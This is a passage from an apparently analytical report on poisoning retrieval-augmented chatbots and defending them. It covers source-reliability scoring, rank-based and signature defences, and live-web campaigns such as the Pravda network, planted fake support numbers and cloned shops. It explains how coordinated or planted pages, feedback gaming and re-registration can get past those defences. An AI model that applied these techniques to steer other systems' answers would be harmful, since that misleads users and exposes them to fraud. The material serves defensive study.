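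Adding the attacked question to the set would not help much either. If the system catches a Sybil giving one false answer, the Sybil still has 199 correct answers out of 200, and its weight falls only from 19 to 18.9. Honest sources have a weight of 17, so the Sybil would have to be wrong on more than 20 queries to drop below them. A rule that removed any source after a single error would also remove every honest source in the example, since each makes about 20 mistakes in 200 queries.

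### Updating scores after every answer

The system could also keep adjusting its estimates while people use it. Lu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain*, built a system in which each data owner runs their own source and users report whether the answers were right. All sources start with a score of 10. After each answer that draws on a retrieved document d from source i, the score changes as follows:

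Rᵢ increases by f(d) if the answer was right, and decreases by f(d) if it was wrong

The number f(d) measures how much the document contributed to the answer. The system then ranks documents by a mixture of relevance and the source's score:

final score = (1 − α) × relevance + α × σ(Rᵢ)

The function σ rescales the scores to between 0 and 1, and α sets how much reliability matters. A separate usefulness score measures how often the reader uses a source's documents, and sources with higher usefulness are more likely to be searched.

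The test used six sources with different amounts of damage, from 0% to 100%. In one version, Lu and colleagues replaced words of the correct answers with random ones. With a small Llama model as the reader, accuracy rose from 31% to between 43% and 50% after 500 warm-up queries, depending on how they calculated f(d). The same model reached 44% on undamaged sources without reliability scores. A larger Llama model improved from 37% to between 43% and 47%, compared with 49% on undamaged sources. The share of documents from the undamaged source rose from about 40% to over 80%.

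The gains were only one to three percentage points when each source held different documents. In that setting, the system sometimes ranked an irrelevant document from a reliable source above a relevant document from a less reliable one. Setting α to 1, which removes relevance from the final ranking, lowered the small model's accuracy to about 34% in the version with damaged words. Sources on the web hold very different documents, so the smaller gains are probably a better guide to the gains there.

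As in the RA-RAG experiments, the false information was random and the sources did not coordinate. Coordinated sources could exploit the update rule in several ways. Suppose a typical document changes the score by 0.2. A source that starts at 10 and contributes to 100 correct answers has a score of 30, and one lie that a user reports lowers it to 29.8. If the user believes the lie and marks the answer as correct, the score rises to 30.2. People often ask questions because they don't know the answer, so this could happen often. The attacker can also create Sybil users to praise its own sources, and a source with a score below 10 can register under a new name to return to 10.

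Lu and colleagues store the scores on a blockchain, a public record that no single participant can rewrite. This prevents an administrator from secretly favouring a source, and anyone can trace a change in a score back to a query. The record doesn't establish that the feedback was honest. At October 2025 prices, updating two sources at once cost about 3.5 cents, so a million questions would cost roughly $35,000.

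### Changing how reliability affects the choice

Some repairs change how the system uses the reliability estimates, not the estimates themselves. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) multiplies a passage's relevance by the reliability of its source instead of adding the two. Suppose an irrelevant passage (relevance 0.1) comes from a perfectly reliable source (reliability 1) and a relevant passage (0.8) comes from a doubtful one (0.2). Adding with α = 0.5 gives 0.55 and 0.50, so the irrelevant passage ranks first. Multiplying gives 0.10 and 0.16, which puts the relevant passage first.

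Multiplication therefore avoids part of the problem that Lu and colleagues encountered, but it can give too little weight to a correct passage from an unknown site. It also gives more weight to a false passage from a Sybil with a high reliability score. The paper's test with injected passages covers only limited conditions.

When there are many retrieved documents, *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) samples them at random instead of always taking the top of the list. Documents with a better reliability signal, such as a high search rank, are more likely to be sampled, and the method then combines the results from the samples. For smaller sets, it looks for a large group of documents that don't contradict each other, giving preference to the more reliable ones.

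With four draws in proportion to weight from the sixteen honest sources and four Sybils, each draw would pick a Sybil 22% of the time. The Sybils would get at least three of the four draws in about 3.5% of cases, instead of taking all four places every time. Another 17% of cases would split two and two, and the Sybils would narrowly win those on weight. The attack would still succeed about one time in five, and the same question could get different answers on different days. More draws would reduce both problems but require more calls to the reader.

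*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) groups RA-RAG and ReliabilityRAG among the defences that make a system less dependent on any single passage. When one owner runs many sites, these defences reduce dependence on that owner only if the reliability signal is one the owner can't reproduce across those sites.

An operator could also estimate reliability separately for each topic, so that a site that is accurate about geography gets no credit when it writes about technology companies. The attacker would then have to build a good record on the topic being attacked. But dividing 200 queries among 20 topics leaves only ten per topic. For a source that is right 90% of the time, the typical error in the estimate then rises from about two percentage points to more than nine. The operator would need 4,000 queries to restore the original precision, and for specialised topics there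 may not be enough independent sources to answer them.

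## 2025 to 2026: Fake sites and planted pages on the live web

Researchers who poison a test collection know which passages are false and how many of them the retriever returned. Someone testing ChatGPT or Gemini from outside sees only the question, the answer and usually some links, not the retrieved passages, their ranking or how much the operator trusts each site. A false answer may come from one planted page, a hundred planted pages or the model's training. Evidence from the live web can therefore show that chatbots repeat false claims, but it seldom shows how many sources this took.

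### The Pravda network

The best-known case with many sources is Pravda, a network of pro-Kremlin websites. According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, the network has about 150 sites. They look independent of each other but republish material from Russian state media, pro-Kremlin influencers and officials. They fit the definition of Sybils, and their agreement adds no evidence for the original claim.

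The American Sunlight Project, a non-profit that studies disinformation, estimates that the network publishes more than 10,000 articles a day, or over 3.6 million a year, in at least 46 languages (reported in Daily Declaration, 2025). The true numbers are probably higher, because the sample left out some of the most active sites. A filter for near-duplicate text could catch copies within one language, but not translations, which share almost no wording with the original.

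Honest websites also link to the network. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) counted 1,907 links to 162 affiliated sites from 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. In a link-based method such as PageRank or TrustRank, each of these links would pass some of Wikipedia's score to the network. But a link doesn't always express trust. Users on X cited the sites both to support pro-Kremlin claims and to debunk them.

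### Why one audit found 33% and another 5%

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. In their report on the audit, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) conclude that the network deliberately targets the data that chatbots retrieve. They cite a talk in Moscow by John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist who told Russian officials that pushing Russian narratives could change AI worldwide. The talk is evidence of intent but can't show that the plan worked.

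The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* reports that the chatbots repeated the false story in 33.5% of their answers, debunked it in 48.2% and gave an inconclusive answer in 18.2%. Some of the answers that debunked a story still cited misleading sources.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) reached a very different conclusion. Sadeghi defines LLM grooming as publishing low-credibility content at scale so that AI systems retrieve and use it. A data void is a topic on which reliable outlets have published little or nothing. Alyukov and colleagues tested four chatbots with 13 prompts, which they submitted from Manchester and Bern. UTS (2025) quotes their main results, which the table compares with NewsGuard's.

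| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Published | March 2025 | October 2025 |
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Topics | 15 false stories spread by the network | Kremlin-linked claims, some general and some very specific |
| Answers that repeated a false claim | 33.5% | 5% |
| Answers that referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites | not part of the score | 8% |

Part of the gap probably comes from the choice of topics. NewsGuard tested only stories that the network was known to have spread. Alyukov and colleagues retested some of NewsGuard's examples but also wrote their own prompts. Their Al Jazeera article, *Is Russia really ‘grooming’ Western AI?*, gives US biological laboratories in Ukraine as an example of a general topic and NATO facilities in particular Ukrainian towns as an example of a very specific one. The few references to Pravda sites came almost entirely from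 specific prompts that closely matched a Pravda story and asked about details missing from mainstream coverage.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a chatbot repeats the false claim 40% of the time when a question falls into a data void, and 2% of the time otherwise. The same chatbot would repeat the claim 32.4% of the time on a test with 80% of its questions in data voids, but 5.8% of the time on a test with 10% in data voids.

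The questions were also worded differently. According to Daily Declaration, one of NewsGuard's questions was "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", which assumes that he banned Donald Trump's social network. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he had banned it. Their appendix (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*) lists no references to Pravda sites for this prompt. The UTS article describes a later check by its author, in which ChatGPT and Copilot called this story and another of NewsGuard's false and linked to fact-checkers. The check was only a quick one, and NewsGuard had published its findings months earlier, so fact-checks and fixes by the operators may have changed the answers.

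Neither study's scoring establishes what caused the chatbots' answers. NewsGuard counted a repeated story regardless of where the chatbot had found it. Because the Pravda sites copy other outlets, a chatbot could have taken the same story from Russian state media. Counting citations helps only partly, since a chatbot can use a page without citing it or cite a page to reject it.

Alyukov and colleagues call their analysis small-scale. Each of the 13 prompts makes up nearly 8% of the sample, so replacing one or two could change the rates considerably. The study is good evidence that the network doesn't broadly influence chatbots' answers on Russia and Ukraine, but weaker evidence that the seeding has no effect, because an attacker can also create a data void by inventing a story that nobody else has written about.

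Lawfare takes a position between the two, attributing some failures to false stories that gradually spread into search results and others to deliberate attempts to corrupt AI systems. The motive makes little difference to a defence based on votes, because if only Pravda sites answer a question, their answer wins whether or not it was written for chatbots. This fits the benchmark of Zhang and colleagues, in which the PoisonedRAG attack rarely succeeded once the collection contained many passages with the correct answer. Both studies used questions that researchers had written, so it is unknown how often real users ask questions in data voids.

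The network may also reach chatbots through their training data. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) examined Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use for training. The archive held 37 pages from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later, still a tiny share of the about two billion pages in each monthly release. DFRLab couldn't test whether a model had memorised them, because most appeared after the December 2023 knowledge cutoff of the model it used, Llama 3.1 405B.

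Older material suggests that the number of pages does not reliably predict what a model learns. The model could reproduce an article by the Russian broadcaster RT almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. DFRLab could not get the model to reproduce anything from another Russian operation that had nearly 10,000 archived pages.

### One blog post

Landymore reports in *ChatGPT Caught Recommending “Products” That Are Just Scams* that in 2026 a BBC journalist got ChatGPT to tell other users he was a renowned hot-dog-eating champion, a claim he had made up and published in a blog post designed to influence the chatbot. He needed only that one page, without other coordinated sources.

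The journalist had created a data void, since no honest page was likely to discuss whether he had won such a title. Voting would not have removed the false title. Suppose RobustRAG retrieves ten passages, one from the blog and nine that don't mention the title. The nine produce "I don't know" replies, which RobustRAG discards, leaving one answer. With the settings for short answers, a keyword then needs to appear in at least 0.2 answers, so one answer is enough to keep the false title.

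An operator could require a second source for each claim, but the journalist could have written a second post under another name. The rule would also remove true claims that appear on only one page, such as the opening hours on a small museum's website.

A single page can also benefit from the reputation of the site that hosts it. Captain (2025), in *Holiday Shopping on ChatGPT Raises Scam Concerns*, describes a case from research that the security company Netcraft published in July 2025. Perplexity answered a question about a bank with a phishing page (a fake page that collects login details) at the top. The page was on a reputable host, so a score for the whole domain would have given it credit for other people's pages.

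Models can also give bad links without any planted page. Netcraft asked models from the GPT-4.1 family for the login pages of 50 brands, and about a third of the 97 domains they named did not belong to the brand. Most of the wrong domains were unregistered or inactive, and none was an active phishing site, but a scammer could later register one of the unregistered ones. Netcraft did not say that the models could search the web, so they may have guessed the addresses.

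### The same phone number in many places

The campaign researchers call Dark Sourcery, reported in September 2026, is closer to the attacks in the earlier experiments. Scammers publish false customer support contacts for well-known companies and hope chatbots will repeat them. According to IlSoftware.it, they use posts, PDFs, reviews and fake support pages. The security firm Vigilance Security counted at least 374 affected companies, including Lufthansa, Bank of America and Airbnb. This is the firm's own figure, not an independent census.

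Kurir's *Pitate ChatGPT za pomoć, a on vas može poslati prevarantima* reports that the researchers found tens of thousands of pages with false contacts, login links or software updates. If at least 20,000 pages were spread over the 374 companies, each company would have more than 50 on average, several times the number of passages in a typical top-k context.

The researchers also phoned some of the numbers. The people who answered offered help with a flight booking or a bank account, and the conversation could then turn to the caller's card details. The calls confirm that some of the contacts were fraudulent, but the number of victims is unknown.

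Ariel Simon, the firm's vice-president of research, said that the scammers used university and institutional sites as well as forums, social networks and reviews. Giving each site one vote does not stop this, because many of the sites have different owners. The scammers control the false text on each site but not the site itself, so the pages are coordinated even though the sites are not Sybils.

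Planting pages on trusted sites also defeats a defense that assigns fixed trust scores by domain type. With the scores in MIRAGE's table, two planted PDFs on university sites would outweigh a bank's own .com site by 1.60 to 0.50.

Agreement among pages is easy to fake for a phone number, because pages with different wording can contain the same digits. An operator could counter this by accepting a support number only if it also appears on the company's official site. Planting more pages would then not help an attacker, but the operator would have to know which site is official.

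Vigilance Security says the manipulation works better when scammers combine different kinds of sources. That is plausible, since more pages give a search system more chances to find the scammers' number. But there was no controlled comparison, because the scammers had already published the pages. Measuring the effect would require planting the same number on one page and then on many, with everything else unchanged.

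### Cloned shops

An attack on a phone number query succeeds only if the chatbot gives the false number instead of the real one. A shopping answer often lists several sites, so a fake shop can succeed by appearing alongside genuine ones, and it doesn't need a majority of the retrieved passages.

In June 2026, Ask Silver, a service that checks for scams, reported that ChatGPT had linked to copies of the websites of two British retailers, Russell & Bromley and Dunelm. According to TechSpot's *PSA* (2026), the copies offered discounts of up to 80%, took orders and delivered nothing. Russell & Bromley had gone into administration in January, and the retailer Next had absorbed it, so the brand no longer had its own website. This was another data void, but Dunelm still had an official site, so a missing site can't fully explain the links.

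The evidence points more towards retrieval than towards poisoning of the model itself, which Anna Jones of Ask Silver suggested might have happened. OpenAI responded by removing the fake sites from its search index, which would have done little if ChatGPT had learned the addresses in training.

Infobae's *Los chatbots de IA recomendaron tiendas falsas* (2026) describes two later, larger tests. In July, the firm Searchable published results from more than 72,000 questions about British shops. About one in 15 answers with web addresses pointed to a dead link, a copy or a different business. In September, Podqi, a brand-protection company, tested 151 brands. Podqi counted an answer as risky if it showed a shop that imitates a real one or sells counterfeits, a brand's old domain that someone else has registered, or a dead site that anyone could buy.

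| Chatbot | Searchable: faulty links | Podqi: risky sites |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 10% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 4% | 8% |
| Gemini | 5% | 4% |

The two columns measure different things, but Perplexity did worst in both.

unwire.hk's *AI 購物搜尋推薦假網店 研究發現有問題網站比例近一成* (2026) gives more detail on Podqi's test. Each chatbot gave 2,265 answers, or 15 per brand. The answers named 4,437 domains, of which Podqi classed 718 as risky: 351 as suspected fakes and 367 as dead. More than half of the risky domains were therefore not operating as shops, and the 15% for Perplexity is not the share of answers that led to a scam. Some of the dead addresses may also be the model's own mistakes, as in Netcraft's test.

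Podqi counted any answer that included a risky site, even if the chatbot warned about it. Of these answers, 57% presented the site as a place to shop, 34% listed it without comment and 9% gave a warning. ChatGPT warned in 24% of its risky answers. From these figures, the three chatbots gave roughly 55 warnings in about 610 risky answers, and around 43 of those warnings came from ChatGPT. Perplexity and Gemini together therefore warned in about 3% of theirs.

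The chatbots were most likely to show risky sites when reliable information was scarce. Risky sites appeared in 16% of answers to questions about regional websites or international delivery, and the chatbots sometimes listed local shops for brands that have none. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT et Gemini peuvent vous diriger vers de faux sites marchands* reports that risky sites came up about half as often for large brands as for small ones. In one answer, Perplexity misidentified a page as the official site of the clothing brand Stüssy and recommended it for authentic goods.

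Podqi has a commercial interest in these results, and one of the brands it tested, Madhappy, is its client. It also wrote the questions, so the percentages may not match what ordinary shoppers see. The test doesn't identify who owns the 351 suspected fakes. They could belong to a few organised groups or to hundreds of unrelated scammers, and one fake shop may have been enough to cause each bad answer.

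Criminals use fake download pages in a similar way. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft warns AI chatbots may be sending victims to malicious websites*, Microsoft found that chatbots had recommended fake download sites for popular PC tools such as HWMonitor. The downloads installed software that gave attackers access to the user's computer. It remains unclear how the criminals got chatbots to mention the sites.

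### What operators have done

The clearest response is to remove a site from the search index. Retail Gazette's *Scam warning as fake retailer websites appearing in ChatGPT search results* reports that OpenAI did this with the Russell & Bromley copies, and that Next worked to have the sites themselves taken down. Removal works immediately for a known domain, however reliable the site looks. But somebody first has to find and report the site, and the scammer can open another one.

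The same problem arises with the Pravda network. DFRLab notes that an operator can block the network's domains when a chatbot searches the web, but removing content that a model has already learned requires expensive retraining. Daily Declaration considers blocking only the existing sites futile because the network keeps expanding. Blocking still forces the network to start again with domains that have no history, so the value of blocking depends on how much the chatbot's operator trusts new sites.

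Search engines also have rules against these methods. In March 2024, Google revised its spam policies to cover pages mass-produced to manipulate rankings, third-party pages that exploit a host's reputation, and expired domains bought for their old ranking. These categories match much of what the Pravda network, Dark Sourcery and the sellers behind re-registered shop domains do. However, a rule against mass production doesn't apply to a single blog post, and other companies' chatbots don't have to follow Google's policies.

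After the Podqi test, OpenAI said it was improving its safeguards against deceptive sites in shopping results. Google said Gemini can make mistakes and shows links so that users can check its answers. Perplexity called itself the most accurate AI in research tests but did not explain the Stüssy answer. Links are useful when a chatbot has misread a good page, but they help much less when the linked page is fake, because a shopper who follows a link to a cloned shop will find a page that appears to confirm the answer.

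## 2025 to 2026: Trust signals from outside the documents

To spot a false page, a chatbot's operator can also use information from outside the page, such as its search ranking, the kind of organisation that published it, or whether anyone checked the publisher's identity. The impossibility result for votes alone no longer applies if honest sources have such a signal and Sybils cannot get it as easily.

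### Finding passages that agree

*ReliabilityRAG*, published in September 2025, uses search rank as its trust signal. Three of its researchers had worked on RobustRAG. The paper argues that because search engines have spent two decades fighting manipulation, it is harder to get a false page to the top of the results than to get it listed.

The basic version handles up to about 20 passages:

1. As in RobustRAG, the reader answers from each passage alone, and passages that produce "I don't know" drop out.
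2. A smaller model, trained to recognise contradictions between statements, compares every pair of answers.
3. The system draws a graph with one node per passage, and connects two passages if the model gives at least a 50% probability that their answers contradict each other.
4. It finds the largest set of passages in which no two are connected. Mathematicians call this a maximum independent set.
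5. If several sets are equally large, it takes the one with the best-ranked passage. If they share that passage, it compares their next-best ones, and so on.
6. The reader writes the final answer from the passages in the chosen set.

Step 4 checks every possible subset. With 20 passages there are about a million, which takes a computer only milliseconds.

This method gives the reader model whole passages, which helps with longer answers, whereas RobustRAG passes only keywords to its last step. Without an attack, biographies written by Mistral scored 73.5 out of 100 with this method and 58.6 with RobustRAG's keyword method.

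### Rank breaks ties but doesn't overrule a majority

The following cases use five passages. The false ones all name Tim Cook as OpenAI's CEO, the correct ones all name Sam Altman, and the contradiction test makes no mistakes.

| Ranks of correct passages | Ranks of false passages | Irrelevant | Largest set | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5 | none | {1, 2, 3} | Altman |
| 1, 2 | 3, 4, 5 | none | {3, 4, 5} | Cook |
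| 1, 2 | 4, 5 | 3 | tie, {1, 2} wins on rank | Altman |
| 2, 4 | 1, 5 | 3 | tie, {1, 5} wins on rank | Cook |

In the second case, the system discards the two top search results, although both are correct. The published algorithm compares the sizes of the sets first and considers rank only if the sizes are equal. The researchers write that the algorithm favours the view of the highest-ranked documents when a question has several defensible answers, but in their pseudocode this is true only when the sets are the same size.

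Breaking ties by rank is still useful because the contradiction test can be wrong. Suppose the false passages are at ranks 4 and 5, and the test mistakenly finds a contradiction between passages 2 and 3. The largest correct sets are then {1, 2} and {1, 3}, the same size as {4, 5}, and breaking the tie by rank preserves the correct answer.

The researchers suggest a variant that gives each passage a weight and chooses the set with the largest total. If the top passage had a weight of 1 and each later passage had 70% of the weight of the one above it, the top two would total 1.7 and the other three about 1.07, so the correct answer would win the second case. But two false passages at the top would then beat three correct ones below them. If the weight fell by only 10% per rank, the three lower passages would still win, by 2.20 to 1.90.

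### What the guarantee covers

If the contradiction test is perfect, the honest passages all agree, and the attacker controls fewer than half of the passages, the chosen set contains exactly the honest ones. The weaker theorem for an imperfect test requires that the attacker control at most a fifth of the passages and that the test's errors be rare enough and independent. The chance of selecting a false passage then shrinks exponentially as the number of passages grows.

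This is weak evidence about a context of ten passages, so the researchers also ran simulations. They assumed that the test wrongly finds a contradiction in 5% of pairs of honest passages and misses 20% or 40% of the contradictions between honest and false passages. The system almost never selected a false passage until the attacker controlled more than about three passages out of ten, or seven out of 20.

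These limits count only passages that answer the question. In the Google results that the researchers collected for their tests, an average of 26% of passages for RealtimeQA questions contained the correct answer word for word, compared with 31% for Natural Questions and 19% for TriviaQA, another standard question set. That is about two or three passages out of ten, although others may express the answer differently. Three or four coordinated passages could therefore often form the largest set.

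### Sampling from longer lists

Checking every subset of a 50-passage list would take too long, so for longer lists the system draws 20 samples of two passages each, weighted by rank. The reader model answers from each sample, and the system looks for the largest set of samples whose answers don't contradict each other.

In the main tests, each passage had 90% of the weight of the one above it. The top passage had about a 10% chance of being selected in each draw, and the fiftieth had about a 0.06% chance. The top seven passages together had 52% of the weight, so in this version a few highly ranked passages can outweigh a much larger number below them.

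If false passages have a share η of the total weight, the chance that a sample of two contains none of them is

p = (1 − η)²

With η = 0.1, p is 81%, so at least half of the 20 samples are clean with a probability of about 98% or more. The guarantee then holds if the contradiction step works whenever most samples are clean. Once η exceeds about 29%, fewer than half of the samples are clean on average. With the weights above, an attacker can reach that point by controlling the top four passages, but would need 39 if they were at the bottom of the list.

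The table shows how often Mistral answered RealtimeQA questions correctly when one passage contained an injected instruction.

| Passages retrieved | Method | No attack | Attack at top rank | Attack at lowest rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No defence | 64% | 49% | 12% |
| 10 | RobustRAG, keywords | 56% | 53% | 55% |
| 10 | ReliabilityRAG | 70% | 68% | 60% |
| 50 | No defence | 67% | 41% | 9% |
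| 50 | RobustRAG, keywords | 51% | 48% | 51% |
| 50 | ReliabilityRAG, sampling | 72% | 54% | 72% |

Without a defence, attacks at the bottom of the list did more damage, probably because Mistral gives more weight to text near the end of its input. In repeated runs, the sampling version reversed this, with an attack success rate of about 22% when the false passage was at the top and 1% when it was at the bottom. RobustRAG had a lower attack success rate when the false passage was at the top.

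Passages with false evidence gave similar results. The defence added less than half a second per question with ten passages and about a second with 50.

The researchers also designed an attack against the contradiction test, using a poisoned passage that leads to an answer naming both the true and the false option. When this passage ranked first, the system selected it for 72% of the questions, compared with 61% for the ordinary attack. Accuracy did not fall, because the reader usually gave the answer supported by the other passages.

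### How much the tests say about rank

A further experiment used several false passages at once. The researchers first replaced every passage that lacked the correct answer with a rephrased one that contained it. With the last four of ten passages under attack, ReliabilityRAG answered about 52% of RealtimeQA questions correctly, twice as many as RobustRAG. The false passages were a clear minority, though, because the other six all contained the correct answer.

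With 50 passages, the sampling version also held up reasonably well when the attacker controlled the last 20. Those 20 are 40% of the passages, but they carry less than 4% of the total under the standard weights. The test therefore shows that the system can ignore the bottom of a list, but not that it can resist a coalition with 40% of the influence.

In another experiment, the researchers reversed half of the contradiction results at random, which made the contradiction test no better than chance. With the false passage in last place, accuracy was still 51%, compared with 12% without a defence. Much of the protection against a single passage must therefore come from other parts of the procedure, such as reading passages separately and favouring higher-ranked ones. Protection against a coalition would depend far more on how well the contradiction test works.

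The rankings in these tests also measured relevance, not a search engine's trust in a site. The researchers re-ranked short snippets from Google by relevance, and an attacker can write a highly relevant passage. The researchers then placed the false passages at fixed positions, so the experiments show what happens if an attacker is stuck at a low rank, but they don't test how hard it is to get a high one.

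### Fixed weights by type of source

An operator can also give each type of publisher a fixed weight, as MIRAGE does for web domains. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* tested this in July 2026 with health information. The researchers chose the weights by which the system multiplies relevance:

| Type of source | Weight |
|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed research | 0.95 |
| Government | 0.90 |
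| Established news | 0.75 |
| Organisation's report | 0.70 |
| Blog | 0.50 |
| User-generated | 0.40 |
| Unknown | 0.35 |
| AI-generated | 0.30 |

Ten of the collection's 120 documents contained false medical claims, and the researchers labelled those ten as user-generated or AI-generated. For each of ten questions, the system retrieved the 15 most relevant documents, reordered them by weighted score and kept five.

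The share of relevant documents in the top five rose from 0.48 to 0.72, but a document counted as relevant if it was on the right topic, whether or not it was true. The share of false documents fell only from 0.32 to 0.28, or from 16 places out of 50 to 14. It fell for four questions, stayed the same for four and rose for two. According to the table of results, at least one false document reached the top five for every question both with and without the weights, an exposure rate of 100%.

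The weights can only bring trusted documents forward if there are enough of them on the topic. A false user post with a relevance of 0.90 scores 0.90 × 0.40 = 0.36, while a government page with a relevance of 0.35 scores only about 0.35 × 0.90 = 0.32. The weights can also move a false document above a more relevant honest one. An honest page of unknown type with a relevance of 0.80 scores 0.28, while a false user post with a relevance of 0.75 scores 0.30.

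The test used ten questions, so the fall from 16 places to 14 could easily be chance. It also favoured the defence because every false document had an honest label. The researchers found that false documents were harder to suppress when their labels were more trusted, but give no figures. Relabelling an AI-generated text as a government document would triple its score.

A false document on the web can have a trusted label that nobody forged, as when the Dark Sourcery scammers planted phone numbers on university sites.

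### Signed documents

A digital signature makes a label harder to forge. Software first computes a hash of the text, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. The publisher then signs the hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this text.

*RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) applies this to government chatbots that answer questions about taxes and benefits. When somebody adds a document, the system removes hidden text, computes the hash and checks the signature. It rejects new documents with a missing or invalid signature. Each publisher also has a trust level: 1.0 for laws and federal regulations, 0.8 for agency publications, 0.6 for reports by the government's auditors, 0.3 for public comments and 0.1 for old unsigned material. Retrieval multiplies relevance by this number, or by a power of it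 if the operator wants trust to count for more or less.

Signatures can't stop a dishonest employee who has a valid key, so RAGShield also compares each new document with the existing collection. It looks for conflicts with official documents, claims that no other document supports, and documents unusually far from the others on their topic.

Patil tested the system on 500 Wikipedia passages with 63 attack documents and 200 questions.

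| Attacker | No defence | Signatures only | Content checks only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider without a signature | 13.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Forger | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Insider with a valid key | 8.0% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Insider who knows the defence | 11.0% | 11.0% | 0% | 0% |

As expected, signatures stopped outsiders and did nothing against insiders. The results are weaker evidence for the full system, because the content checks alone stopped every attack in the table. The attacks were also much weaker than PoisonedRAG, which succeeded on at least 88% of Natural Questions. Patil simulated the signatures and the competing defences instead of using full implementations.

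The check for conflicts flags a new document if its embedding is similar but not nearly identical to that of an official document. It doesn't test whether the two disagree, so it could also flag an honest announcement of a new tax rule. Patil reports no false alarms, but a collection of 500 passages is too small to show that the check reliably avoids them.

An insider who edited existing documents succeeded on 17.5% of the questions. Each edit changed a single number, such as 1788 to 1789, and the content checks looked only at new documents. Patil suggests storing a hash of every document and checking it regularly, which would reveal such edits. An insider who is also authorised to approve changes could still get a new signature for the edited text.

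Patil also presents a proof that, against outsiders, the attack success rate is at most (1 − p) times the rate without the defense, where p is the share of documents that are signed. If 90% were signed, attacks would succeed at no more than a tenth of the original rate. But it is doubtful that the success rate falls in proportion to the share of unsigned documents, because three altered documents about the targeted question can fill most of a top-k context even if 99% of the collection is signed.

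On the open web, a signature helps only after somebody decides which keys to trust, because a Sybil can create a key and correctly sign its own false page. Patil notes that even within government, most documents don't yet have signatures.

### Reputation among registered participants

Some RAG systems search only the collections of known participants, such as a group of hospitals, so the operator can judge each participant by its past contributions. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Combating Knowledge Corruption in Agent Systems*, propose SecureCollaRAG, which checks information against several sources and keeps updating a credibility score. The score is calculated by a graph neural network, a model that learns from connections between items. Wang and colleagues describe the system as Byzantine-tolerant, meaning that it should keep working when some participants behave arbitrarily and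 possibly maliciously. Such tolerance normally requires a limit on how many participants are malicious, which registration has to enforce.

A participant can also lie about what its collection contains. Mu's *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* studies systems in which documents stay with their owners and a central server sends each question to the participants whose self-written profiles suit it best. For example, a malicious participant can forge a heart specialist's profile, receive questions about heart disease and return false passages.

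Mu found that filtering out unusual profiles doesn't solve this, because standard statistical filters often penalised honest specialists, whose profiles really do differ from everyone else's. Encrypting the profiles didn't help either, because the server still has to compare them with questions. Encryption also made the attacker harder to identify. Mu therefore proposes ignoring what participants claim about themselves and scoring them on the quality of the passages they return. According to the thesis, this identified malicious participants even when they tried to avoid detection.

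Lu and colleagues' system also learned from feedback, but a source with a bad score could rejoin under a new name. Controlled registration prevents this because the operator can exclude the organisation behind the name. Participants can still build a good record before lying, and somebody still has to judge whether the returned passages were true.

### An identity gate in federated learning

Outside retrieval, *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar, 2026) directly compares checking identities with checking contributions. In its setting, hospitals train a shared model without exchanging patient records. Each hospital trains the model on its own data and sends the changed parameters to a server, which combines them. None of the study's numbers can be transferred to RAG, but the server faces a similar problem because it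 has to combine contributions without knowing how many of the contributors are really the same party.

The task was to predict which patients would die in hospital. Between 2 and 15 Sybils joined ten simulated hospitals. Tertulino and colleagues measured performance as AUC, the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Without an attack, the model reached 0.87 to 0.89, depending on how the server combined the contributions.

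The study compared several rules that use only the contributions. The median takes the middle value of each parameter. Krum selects the contribution closest to its neighbours. FoolsGold gives less weight to participants whose contributions are too similar, on the theory that Sybils resemble each other. The identity gate instead accepts contributions only from hospitals with a credential from a trusted authority, regardless of content. The table shows the AUC with ten hospitals and ten Sybils.

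| Defence | Sybils send identical random values | Sybils vary their values | Sybils train on reversed outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.19 |
| Krum | below 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| FoolsGold | 0.89 | failed (0.46 with only five Sybils) | 0.89 |
| Identity gate, then plain average | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

Every content-based rule failed against at least one strategy, but none failed against all of them. FoolsGold failed because honest hospitals learn similar things from similar patients. Once the Sybils added enough variation, the hospitals looked more coordinated than the Sybils, and FoolsGold gave the Sybils nearly all the weight.

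The credential gate kept Sybils out even when they made up 60% of the participants. This follows almost directly from the study's assumption that the authority never gives a credential to a fake hospital. The experiment confirms that the software enforced the rule, but it did not account for the mistakes that real authorities make.

The gate also did not stop dishonest hospitals that had real credentials. When the largest hospital trained on reversed outcomes, the average AUC fell to 0.75, and when the two largest did, it fell to 0.41. Using the median after the gate kept it at 0.89 in both cases, because one or two dishonest hospitals out of ten are a minority. The two methods work well together because the median depends on an honest majority, which the gate protects.

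Tertulino and colleagues used a blockchain to record which hospitals were admitted, which added about 1% to the training time. They point out that if all the hospitals trust one operator, ordinary digital certificates would exclude Sybils just as well with less overhead. Both methods depend on someone checking who the participants are, which is much easier for hospitals than for websites because hospitals already need a licence.

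### The price of an attack

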